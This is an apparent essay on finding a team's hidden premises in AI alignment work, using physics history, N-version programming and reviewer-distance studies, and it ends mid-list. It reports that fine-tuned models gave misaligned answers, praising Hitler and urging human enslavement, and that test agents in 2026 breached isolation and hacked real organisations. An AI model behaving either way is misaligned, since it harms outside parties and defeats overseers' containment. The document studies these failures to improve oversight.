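Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) carried out one of the tests that Lee and Yang had proposed, and reported it in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*. They cooled radioactive cobalt until a magnetic field could line up the spins of its nuclei, then counted the electrons coming out. The number emitted at an angle θ to the spin should vary as 1 + α cos θ, with α equal to zero if parity is conserved. They estimated α to be negative and at least about 0.4 in size, so more electrons left against the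 spin than along it. The difference faded over about six minutes as the crystal warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment, and it did not appear in two control samples. Other groups soon found a similar asymmetry in the decay of mesons, and Feynman paid the bet he had lost.

Lee and Yang had also checked whether experiments supported other laws in weak interactions. The evidence was good for the conservation of energy, momentum and electric charge, but nobody had shown that weak interactions stay the same when particles are swapped with antiparticles or when time is reversed. Wu's result indicated that the particle-antiparticle symmetry fails too. A team that finds one untested premise should also check related ones.

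Experimenters had seen the effect almost thirty years earlier. In 1928 Richard Cox and two colleagues scattered electrons from a radium source off two gold targets in turn and counted different numbers on the left and on the right. Their Geiger counters were unreliable and some runs showed nothing, but Cox's student Carl Chase repeated the work with a better detector and saw the difference in nearly every reading. Cox and his colleagues even noted in their paper that the two detector positions differed as right-handed axes differ from left-handed ones. But no one connected the result with parity, and one of Cox's co-authors later described the group's understanding of it as close to nil.

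Franklin gives two reasons why the result went unread. First, no theory of the time predicted a difference between left and right, so the experiment didn't support or contradict anything physicists cared about. Second, in 1929 Nevill Mott predicted a different asymmetry, between forward and backward scattering, from an admired theory of the electron, and experimenters spent the next decade looking for that. Lee and Yang overlooked the old papers in their review. The published difference also ran in the opposite direction to the one modern theory predicts, probably because Cox confused his axes when writing up, an explanation that Franklin argues for and Cox eventually accepted.

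An odd result does not expose a premise by itself. The tau and theta puzzle did so because physicists in the 1950s could see which principle it threatened. They already knew that they believed in parity conservation, which had a name and a mathematical form, and Lee and Yang found that the evidence for it did not cover the weak interaction. Insiders can succeed like this if somebody can already state the premise and the field has a test whose result the doubters will accept. The first condition was not met in 1887, when Michelson and Morley failed to detect the ether, because hardly anyone could have stated the premise that time is the same for all observers.

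For the release plan, the team would look for a comparison between how a model behaved in tests and how the same model behaved in use. Further passes on the same tests are like the old beta-decay measurements, since the team would see them whether or not the premise were true. If the only such comparison involved a much weaker model, the premise is in the same position as parity conservation in 1955, because it holds in one case and everybody has extended it to another.

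### Recording what everyone expects

The physicists' bets recorded what they had expected. Most teams keep no such record, and once people know a result, they soon feel that they saw it coming, so the premise it exposed becomes hard to notice again.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further on a small dataset that taught them to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. They asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model from the Qwen family. GPT-4o gave troubling answers to about 20% of non-coding questions, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, apparently a repost of a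 news article. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class.

Betley describes the discovery in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*. His team had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. The researchers asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, and the models gave themselves low scores. The team checked whether the scores were accurate, which is the fourth step of the procedure, instead of dismissing them as noise.

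Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Each respondent read a long list of possible experimental outcomes that mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the respondents as AI safety researchers, whose work was to anticipate such behaviour.

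After the paper came out, several people said the result was obvious. One argued that a model trained to undermine human interests in one area would naturally do so in others, and Evans could answer with the survey. A few people may have had the right idea in advance. Colin Fraser, who comments on language models, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. But according to *On Emergent Misalignment*, he predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, which is much vaguer than the actual result.

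The ratings show that researchers did not expect the result, but not which premise misled them. A researcher might have expected some spillover and still have been astonished by the Hitler result. The most likely candidate is that narrow training has narrow effects. A team relies on this whenever it fine-tunes a model for one task and checks only its performance on that task.

Betley's group could put the right answer on its list because it already had the result. A team writing predictions beforehand can list only the outcomes it can imagine, and it will underestimate the chance of any others, as the mechanics did with the pruned fault tree. An open question, such as how the model will now answer questions about history, can help. Members should also predict things that seem too obvious to measure, because experimenters who measured only what Mott had predicted overlooked the effect that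 mattered. Each member should answer separately and give a probability, and the team should date and keep the answers.

### What the surprise turned out to mean

Working out which premise has failed takes further experiments. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a group at Imperial College London soon found the effect in models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, at higher rates than with insecure code, so the effect did not depend on code. The data did not have to be harmful either. *Position* (2026) reports some misaligned answers from models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences, though many fewer than *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found in models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data.

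| Training data | Share of answers that were misaligned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26.8% (360 of 1,344) | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Financial | 34.5% (464 of 1,344) | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Sports | 27.3% (367 of 1,344) | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Aesthetic preferences | 5.88% (54 of 918 coherent answers) | *Position* |
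| Scatological preferences | 4.52% (47 of 1,039 coherent answers) | *Position* |

*Position* compares its rates with the 4.01% that another team reported for models fine-tuned on misaligned code. The two teams asked different questions, so the gap between the rates is only a rough guide.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment was predictable all along. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's representation of each question lay from the average representation of the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. For the original models, the correlation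 was only −0.07. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues report the correlation for whichever layer of each model gave the best result, although they show that it holds across many layers. Their automatic scores agreed only moderately with human ones, at a correlation of about 0.6. They also made their prediction after the effect was known. If they are right, the old premise was partly right, because the effects of training do fade with distance. But people had judged distance by subject matter, and some questions that seem unrelated are close to the training data in the model's representations.

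In the same paper, Li and colleagues also examined a newer premise that was starting to form, that different datasets produce a common kind of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets develop nearly the same internal "direction" for misalignment, with similarity scores mostly above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues pointed out that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consisted of people asking for advice. When they compared a model trained on medical advice with one trained on insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned, whereas removing a common direction should have made it less so. Rewriting datasets from one format to another, with the content unchanged, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Because the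 three original datasets shared a format, their agreement could not show whether format mattered, although it had looked like three separate confirmations. Li and colleagues, who work in the same field as Soligo, found this by asking what the earlier results had tested.

### The test environments of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case people had relied on a premise about the test environment.

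Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns environments run with an evaluation partner, Irregular. Anthropic's Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. OpenAI relied on a slightly different premise, that the isolation of its environment would hold, but the models broke out.

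Outside events exposed both failures. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. After OpenAI went public on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The review eventually covered 141,006 test runs, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three affected organisations did not know about the incidents until Anthropic contacted them.

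Anthropic had written its premise about internet access into the instructions but had not checked it. The company concedes that checking every route to the internet before the tests began, or watching the logs as they ran, would have helped expose the mistake sooner. Asking which result had last tested the premise would have taken little effort, and apparently none had.

The reason nobody checked is closer to a tacit premise. Anthropic writes that a test environment containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Anyone who thinks so has no reason to secure it as carefully as a system that holds customers' data, which is the standard Anthropic now recommends. OpenAI's isolation failed for a different reason, so it is unclear whether its staff also thought this way. Anthropic's transcripts already contained evidence against the premise, because in some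 runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the systems seemed real. Anthropic searched the transcripts for such signs only after a rival had an accident.

Other groups' surprises are therefore as useful as a team's own. When another developer reports a failure, the team can go down its list of linking sentences and mark each one that the failure calls into question. Anthropic in effect did this and found the first evidence within a day.

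### Comparing textbooks with a rival school

In Kuhn's account, students absorb a field's commitments by solving standard problems, so textbooks are a good place to look for them. Franklin gives an example from introductory physics, where students work out the magnetic force between two currents by applying a right-hand rule twice. They would get the same answer by applying a left-hand rule twice. The mirror principle is built into the exercise, and a student can do such exercises for years without stating the principle.

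Alignment research has few settled textbooks, but reading lists and introductory courses serve the same purpose. The team takes a topic that both schools cover and marks each point that one school explains at length and the other covers in a sentence. That sentence may contain a premise. The method works only where the schools differ. A physicist who compared textbooks in 1950 would have found the right-hand rule in all of them, so the comparison would not have singled it out.

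Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) attempts such a comparison for the whole field. Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, took the term "epistemological vigilance" from French philosophers and sociologists who used it for the habit of questioning the assumptions behind one's own methods. He listed six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make and gave reasons to doubt each in alignment. Most of the reasons concern "strong optimisation", meaning a system that pushes the world very effectively towards particular outcomes.

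| Assumption | What researchers take for granted | Why Shimi doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The problem has limits that they can estimate | Nobody has found a limit on what such a system could do, short of the laws of physics |
| Direct access | They can experiment on the thing itself | The systems that worry him did not exist yet |
| Iteration | They can fail safely and try again | One failure could be a catastrophe |
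| Relaxed ergodicity | They can estimate future behaviour by averaging over what is possible now | Strong optimisation makes improbable outcomes likely |
| Closedness | They can study the problem alone or in a simplified setting | The system would exploit whatever the simplification left out |
| Newtonian behaviour | Interventions have direct, predictable effects | The system would reach the same result by another route |

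Shimi looked for fields that work without these assumptions. Computer scientists design systems in which a message may take any length of time to arrive, geologists study events they cannot repeat, and cancer researchers know that a tumour may adapt when a drug blocks only some of its pathways. A team can use the same method by asking, for each premise, which other fields work without it.

Shimi admits that others had already raised most of these points, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, so part of the field already shared his doubts. One reader asked who held the assumptions, and concluded after reading the whole post that they were the standard assumptions of science. Shimi adds that people at Conjecture expected every one of them to fail by default. His list therefore records what one school thought others were taking for granted,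 especially researchers trained in machine learning.

Shimi could not list what his own school took for granted. All six of his reasons for doubt refer to optimisation, but none of them is about whether future systems would have that kind of power. Another reader questioned that power, objecting that engineers have already optimised the world extremely well and that a superintelligence might not be able to do much more. Shimi discusses strong optimisation openly, but he treats it as settled in the list. The list also omits the premises that he and the machine-learning researchers both held, and nobody can tell from it how many there are.

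Later events also show that a general entry helps little by itself. Shimi published "Closedness", which covers a team that trusts a sealed test environment, four years before the incidents of 2026. But he warned about a powerful system that exploits what its designers left out, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. A reader could have agreed with all six entries and still not have checked the network settings. "Newtonian behaviour" is the entry closest to the premise that narrow training has narrow effects, but his reasons concern systems that work around an intervention, which Betley's models were not doing.

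## Choosing reviewers who do not share the team's premises

Shimi's list contained assumptions that his own school of alignment research already doubted. To find premises that every school holds, a team needs reviewers who learned to think about such problems outside the field. Teams that want more scrutiny usually ask more colleagues instead, but each additional colleague finds less than the one before.

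### Why more insiders stop helping

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the returns fall. Suppose that a share s of a plan's premises is invisible to everyone in the field, and that each reviewer from the field (an insider, for short) overlooks any other premise with probability q. If reviewers overlook things independently, the chance that all k of them overlook a visible premise is q multiplied by itself k times, or qᵏ. Visible premises make up 1 − s of the total, so the share that the whole panel misses is

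s + (1 − s)qᵏ

If s = 0.2 and q = 0.5, one insider misses all of the invisible 20% and half of the other 80%, or 60% in total. Five insiders miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03125, or 22.5%. Ten miss 20.1%, and no number of insiders can bring this below 20%.

Adding one outsider to the five insiders would reduce the share of premises missed from 22.5% to 15.8%, even if the outsider is not very good and spots any given premise only 30% of the time, whether or not the insiders can see it. The outsider would miss 70% of the 22.5% that the insiders missed, which is 15.8%.

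| Panel | Share of premises missed |
|---|---|
| 1 insider | 60.0% |
| 2 insiders | 40.0% |
| 3 insiders | 30.0% |
| 5 insiders | 22.5% |
| 6 insiders | 21.3% |
| 10 insiders | 20.1% |
| 5 insiders and 1 outsider | 15.8% |
| 5 insiders and 2 outsiders | 11.0% |

With these numbers, insiders are the better choice for the first two reviewers, because they find so much of what is visible to them, and the outsider is the better choice for the third. Even an outsider who spotted only 6% of premises would help slightly more than a sixth insider.

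The figures are invented, and nobody has measured s for any field, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on its exact value. With q at 0.5 and the outsider at 30%, the outsider is a better sixth reviewer than another insider whenever s is above about 2%.

The formula also treats all premises as equally important, and it assumes that a reviewer who spots one will mention it and that the team will listen. It leaves out the time a team spends on mistaken objections, which outsiders probably raise more often. It also gives the outsider the same 30% chance of spotting each premise, although someone from another field will be worse at spotting technical ones that insiders can see. This matters little, because the insiders have already found most of those. If the outsider spots 30% of the invisible premises but only 10% of the visible ones, the panel misses 16.3% instead of 15.8%.

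The assumption that insiders overlook premises independently matters more, because it makes a group of insiders seem more thorough than they are. In practice some premises are easier to spot than others. Suppose each insider overlooks half of the visible premises with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.5, but five insiders now miss 33.1% of all premises instead of 22.5%, because they tend to miss the same hard ones. An invisible premise is the extreme case, where the probability of overlooking it is 1.

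### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once relied on the same assumption of independence. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs and fail independently, they will fail together once in a million runs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each write a program from the same specification. The students were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it had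 passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right result more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

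In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up in programs from both universities, which suggests that the faults didn't come only from habits students had picked up from the same teachers. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether they made an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. Even the student with the most experience of this kind of programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

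Knight and Leveson did not think that the specification caused the shared mistakes, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of any problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Knight and Leveson's experiment could not have detected a fault that was also in the reference program. They acknowledge this and say, correctly, that such faults would only strengthen their conclusion. This is the most important case for anyone looking for shared premises, because when everybody makes the same mistake, including the person who marks the answers, the wrong answers are marked correct.

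The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about what the two had done and said. The original paper claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. It covered one fairly small problem, solved mostly by people with little professional experience. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that make programs fail together.

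Writing a program is a different task from reviewing a plan, so the size of the effect will not carry over. The pattern probably will, because in both cases people with similar training work separately on the same hard problem. Reviewers from a second alignment laboratory are in roughly the same position as the programmers from the second university in the experiment. They have not seen the plan and have no stake in it, which helps against groupthink, but they are likely to make mistakes in many of the same places as the team.

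### How distant a reviewer should be

It is tempting to conclude that the more distant the reviewer, the better. The best experiment on distance gives some reason to doubt this.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. About a third of the evaluators had published on these diseases, a third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and a third had no connection to the subject. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what other evaluators thought. Boudreau and colleagues measured how far each proposal was from the evaluator's own work by comparing its subject keywords with those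 of the evaluator's papers.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The gap between the closest and most distant evaluators was about one point, which is large given a standard deviation of 2.6. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that evaluators were marking down their rivals. Scores changed smoothly with distance, with no jump for very close work, and the evaluator's seniority made no difference. The researchers attribute the lower scores to close experts noticing more faults.

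If that is right, approval from a distant reviewer is worth less than approval from a close one, because the distant reviewer may have missed the problems. Nobody knew how good the proposals were, so the experiment can't show whether the experts' extra criticism was justified.

The researchers also measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel proposals scored much lower. The researchers acknowledge that very novel ideas may be worse on average, but they think it more likely that evaluators misjudged ideas that did not fit what they already knew.

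Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that evaluators whose expertise was further from a proposal's topic treated novel proposals any differently. This makes sense if the most novel proposals contradicted something that medical researchers in general take for granted, since a heart specialist and a hormone specialist may hold the same premise. A team whose reviewers all work in machine learning could have the same problem, even if they come from different branches.

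All the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers at one institution. Boudreau and colleagues liken the distances between them to those between subfields, and say they did not study especially distant evaluators or lay people. An organiser considering such reviewers has to reason without data.

A reviewer can expose a shared premise only if they don't hold it and understand the plan well enough to see that the plan depends on it. Reviewers further from the field are less likely to hold the premise, but they are also less likely to understand the plan. If a researcher at another alignment laboratory has a 10% chance of not holding the premise and a 90% chance of understanding the plan, multiplying the two gives a 9% chance of finding the premise. For someone who tests medical devices, the chances might be 60% and 50%, which gives 30%. For a historian of music, they might be 95% and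 5%, which gives about 5%. These numbers are invented too, but with any similar numbers, a reviewer at a middle distance from the field has the best chance.

An organiser can improve a distant reviewer's understanding by explaining the plan, at the risk of teaching them the premise along with it.

### Who is distant from alignment research

The most useful reviewers are those furthest from the team's premise, and job titles are a poor guide to who they are. For example, the release plan assumes that a model will behave in use as it did in the tests. People who monitor the safety of medicines do not make that assumption about drugs. They know that patients differ from trial volunteers, so they keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug is approved. People who design psychological tests would ask whether the questions in a test measure what the test's name suggests. Both groups could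 follow the plan after an hour's explanation.

AI ethics researchers are probably the nearest large group with different premises. Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the difference in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Safety researchers, whose work includes alignment, tend to trace failures to a badly specified objective and worry about control and catastrophe. Ethics researchers trace failures to the institutions and historical inequalities behind a system, and ask whose values the objective represents. An ethics researcher reviewing the release plan would probably want to know who drew up the list of unwanted behaviours and whether the test questions resemble those that real users ask.

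Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They used keyword lists to find papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They classified each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords that matched, and mapped the co-authorships. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same category.

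Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, to see who connects the two groups. According to their abstract, 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the bridging connections, but in the detailed results the figure is for authors, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the chains. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the figure was still 86.4%. So most of the concentration comes from a few people who write with many others, and hardly any of it from the divide between safety and ethics.

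Other results also suggest that the divide is less sharp than the headline figure indicates. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% count as mixed. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9% of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher. That is less than the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, but more than the 15.0% for pairs of two ethics researchers, who are apparently not closely connected to each other either.

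The map is an incomplete guide for choosing reviewers. It leaves out preprints and company reports, where much alignment research appears, and "safety" here covers far more than alignment, since the keywords include "testing" and "validation". Co-authorship also does not show who reads whose work. Roytburg and Miller looked at only one divide, so their results do not show how often alignment researchers work with people in medicine, law or psychology.

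Ethics researchers are a sensible first choice as outside reviewers because they know how the models work and do not share some of the field's premises. But many of them publish at the same machine-learning conferences and use similar tools. Someone who tests models for social bias with a set of standard questions may assume, as the alignment team does, that the answers reveal something stable about the model. A team that suspects such a shared premise should look for reviewers in fields further from machine learning.

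### Is the field insular?

The organiser's task would be easier if outsiders routinely read and criticised alignment research. People in the field disagree about whether this happens. In the online publication Transformer, Celia Ford argued that researchers worried about existential risk had built their own intellectual world, escaping some of academia's burdens and perhaps losing some of its strengths. Some of the readers who replied work in the field.

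Some readers agreed with her. One, who runs an AI safety programme, wrote that the field has a start-up mindset and spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions. As an example, this reader said that leading researchers at AI companies promote interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a possible solution but are not prepared to map out its limits. Others were troubled by the lack of independent review, and one pointed out that outsiders find it hard to trust laboratories that judge the safety of their own models.

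Critics of the article gave examples of the field's openness. One reader noted that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had organised a conference for academics and offered £15 million in grants, and could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. The same reader said that most researchers who train through MATS, a mentoring programme for newcomers to the field, publish at major conferences. Another reader called the criticism a few years out of date. Before ChatGPT, programmes recruited mostly from small communities already worried about AI, but they now look further afield, and one advertises on LinkedIn. That reader also pointed to the variety of organisations doing the research, from companies and government institutes to universities and independent researchers, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison.

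One reader defended insularity, arguing that fast-moving fields need to be closed and that outside interference would destroy what makes them productive.

These are readers' comments, and few of them offer checkable evidence. But the critics' examples mostly concern who joins the field and where its members work, and neither settles whether the field shares premises. Newcomers learn a field's assumptions along with its methods, as Kuhn described, so recruiting widely helps most while the recruits are still new. Foreign intelligence services had different employers but still agreed about Iraq, and the programmers in the experiment came from two universities but still produced shared faults. Publishing at conferences is better evidence of openness, because strangers review the papers, but most of them are machine-learning researchers.

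Insularity has some merit, because a team that had to justify its premises to every visitor would get little done. This is a reason to limit outside review to particular moments, such as before a release, rather than to go without it.

To apply this dispute to a given plan, an organiser can look up whether anyone who trained outside the field has read the plan and replied. If nobody has, it makes little difference how open the field is in general.

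### Language models as outsiders

Language models seem well suited to reviewing a plan from outside the field because they have learned from text in nearly every field, cost very little to consult, and are not candidates for a job with the team. A team could ask ten models from different companies to list the plan's premises and get answers within minutes. But the more often the models make the same mistakes, the less their answers count as ten separate reviews.

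Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure of similarity, also found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend holds, newer models will be better reviewers individually but less useful as a group.

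Some shared mistakes are expected, because people also fall for tempting wrong answers. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) allows a rough comparison. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research typically put the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from other questions, so the gap is only approximate, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

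Kim and colleagues also tested the models as judges, a role closer to a reviewer's. When a model marked answers without an answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It overrated models from its own company even more. Similarly, a reviewer who shares a premise will approve a plan that depends on it. A team that reviews a plan for its own model should therefore not rely on that model, or on others from the same company, to find the gaps.

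The closest test of whether different models have different blind spots is a repeat of the Knight and Leveson experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding tools from several companies, running 23 models in all, and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

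Changing the tool made only a modest difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed exactly the same tests in 65% of pairs written with the same tool and 55% of pairs written with different tools. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points can fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

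Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that combining several programs is useful. Taking a majority vote among three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mainly because it overruled the occasional very bad program. But 5,452 of the 17,296 possible trios still failed, on an average of about 416 tests each, close to the worst trio's 419. Voting removed the individual mistakes but left the shared one almost intact, much as adding insiders does not change s in the formula.

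A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. That figure overstates what the models know, because 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer by luck. It still suggests that a team should read every objection the models raise, even if only one model raises it, and should not drop an objection because most models reject it.

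Asking the same model again in a different way may not help much. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites studies in which training models to be helpful and harmless also narrowed the range of what they write. In other studies it cites, raising the setting that controls randomness produced more incoherence than novelty. So a model told to answer as an anthropologist may use an anthropologist's vocabulary but raise the same objections as before, although none of the studies tested that directly.

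None of these experiments asked models to find unstated premises, and a model may do better at that than at geometry. A team can test this at little cost by giving a model an old plan whose hidden premise has since proved false, with every mention of the failure removed, and seeing whether the model names the premise. The plan has to be obscure or recent, because a model that read about the failure in training will find the premise easily. Until someone has run this test on many plans, it is safest to assume that a group of models adds about as much as one more insider, which is still worth having because models cost little to run.

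### A checklist for choosing reviewers

1. List the steps that the plan depends on most. For each one, look for a field that does similar work without making the same assumption, as drug safety does for the step from tests to use.
2. Find out what each candidate trained in, whom they have written papers with, and which tests and data they use. A different employer counts for little if all of these match the team's.
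3. Before showing a candidate the plan, ask how people in their field would settle a similar question. If the answer sounds just like the team's own, count the candidate as an insider.
4. Give the candidate a short explanation and ask them to describe the plan back. Someone who can't do it after a second attempt is probably too distant to help with this plan.
5. Choose the first two reviewers from inside the field and the third from outside. If there is room for a second outsider, take one from a different field from the first.
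6. Ask whether the candidate hopes for a job, a grant or a joint paper from the team. An outsider who does may keep quiet about exactly the premise that the team wanted them to find.
7. Ask for written objections instead of scores, and keep those that only one reviewer raises.
8. Count all the language models together as one insider, however many the team consults.

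## Running an outsider review

Everyone who can explain the alignment team's release plan to an outsider holds its premise that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests, and may pass it on along with the explanation. The organiser's main task is to get the outsider's questions on paper before that happens:

1. Write a brief of two or three pages that gives the plan, the evidence and the standard for success.
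2. Let the outsider read it alone and write down every question it raises.
3. Explain how the model and the tests work, for a fixed number of hours, and hold back the reasons why people in the field trust them.
4. Ask how the outsider's own field would settle the matter.
5. Log each question in the outsider's words, with the team's answer and the support for that answer.
6. Stop at a limit set in advance, and have one named person answer whatever is still open.

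The six steps are untested as a set. Some follow practices that have worked elsewhere, and others rest on reasoning alone.

### What the outsider reads first

Companies that put their problems to outsiders have had to learn how to write a brief. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solving scientific problems that their own researchers have usually failed to solve. The company's scientists and InnoCentive's staff together write a two- to three-page statement that people from many fields can follow. It covers the problem, the criteria for judging solutions, the deadline and the prize.

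The criteria are the most important part of the brief, because naming a method brings in the premises behind it. Jeppesen and Lakhani give a historical example. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea to a specified accuracy. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, had asserted that only astronomical solutions were possible. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. If Parliament had asked for a better astronomical method, it would have adopted Newton's premise and excluded Harrison's solution.

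Whoever writes the brief for the release plan should therefore ask whether it is sound to release a model that has passed these tests. Asking how to improve the tests would assume that tests can show whether a release is sound.

A short brief leaves out a lot, so the outsider will raise points that the team dealt with long ago, and somebody has to spend time on them. Handing over the full documentation could prevent this, but it uses the field's vocabulary, and a phrase such as "alignment evaluation" already implies that the evaluation measures alignment. An editor from outside the team can replace such phrases in the brief with plain descriptions of what people did.

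### How much to explain

The outsider should read the brief alone and write down questions before talking to anyone on the team. An hour or two is enough. The questions are worth recording even though many will rest on misunderstandings, because each outsider has only one chance to read the brief before the team influences them.

Outsiders then need some explanation of the field, and it is hard to give one without passing on the field's assumptions. Adam Shimi, who listed six questionable assumptions in alignment research, described this problem in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which explains the thinking behind Refine, a three-month programme he ran at the company. He argued that newcomers usually learn alignment from established researchers and absorb their way of seeing the problem, which makes it hard for them to explore a very different approach later.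 Refine offered a general mentor instead of specialists. But participants still prepared by reading five essays on alignment, all by people already prominent in the field, and the first week's schedule included Shimi's own list of assumptions.

The team can freely explain how the tests work, such as who wrote the test questions, how many there are and how the team scores the answers. It should hold back the reasons people trust the tests until the outsider has finished their first list of questions. The drawback is that the outsider will spend some time on objections that a single sentence could have answered.

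A day of explanation is probably enough for a plan of this size, although no study gives a figure. The organiser should watch for signs that the outsider has begun to absorb the premise, such as answering their own questions with the team's reasons or dropping a question without being given any evidence. From then on, the outsider's approval is worth about as much as an insider's, but the questions they asked earlier are still useful.

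### Questions to put to the outsider

Reviewers try to work out what the organiser wants to hear. This happened at AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar in 2026. The organisers wanted the thirty participants, most of them with a background in science or engineering, to look for new ways of framing the alignment problem without worrying about results. They told the participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants did not believe it and tried to produce whatever they thought the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers say that stating the goal outright worked in the end. The organiser of an outsider review can do the same by telling the outsider that the team wants to find out what it takes for granted, and that a list of small corrections would be disappointing.

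Four questions then give the outsider something to work on:

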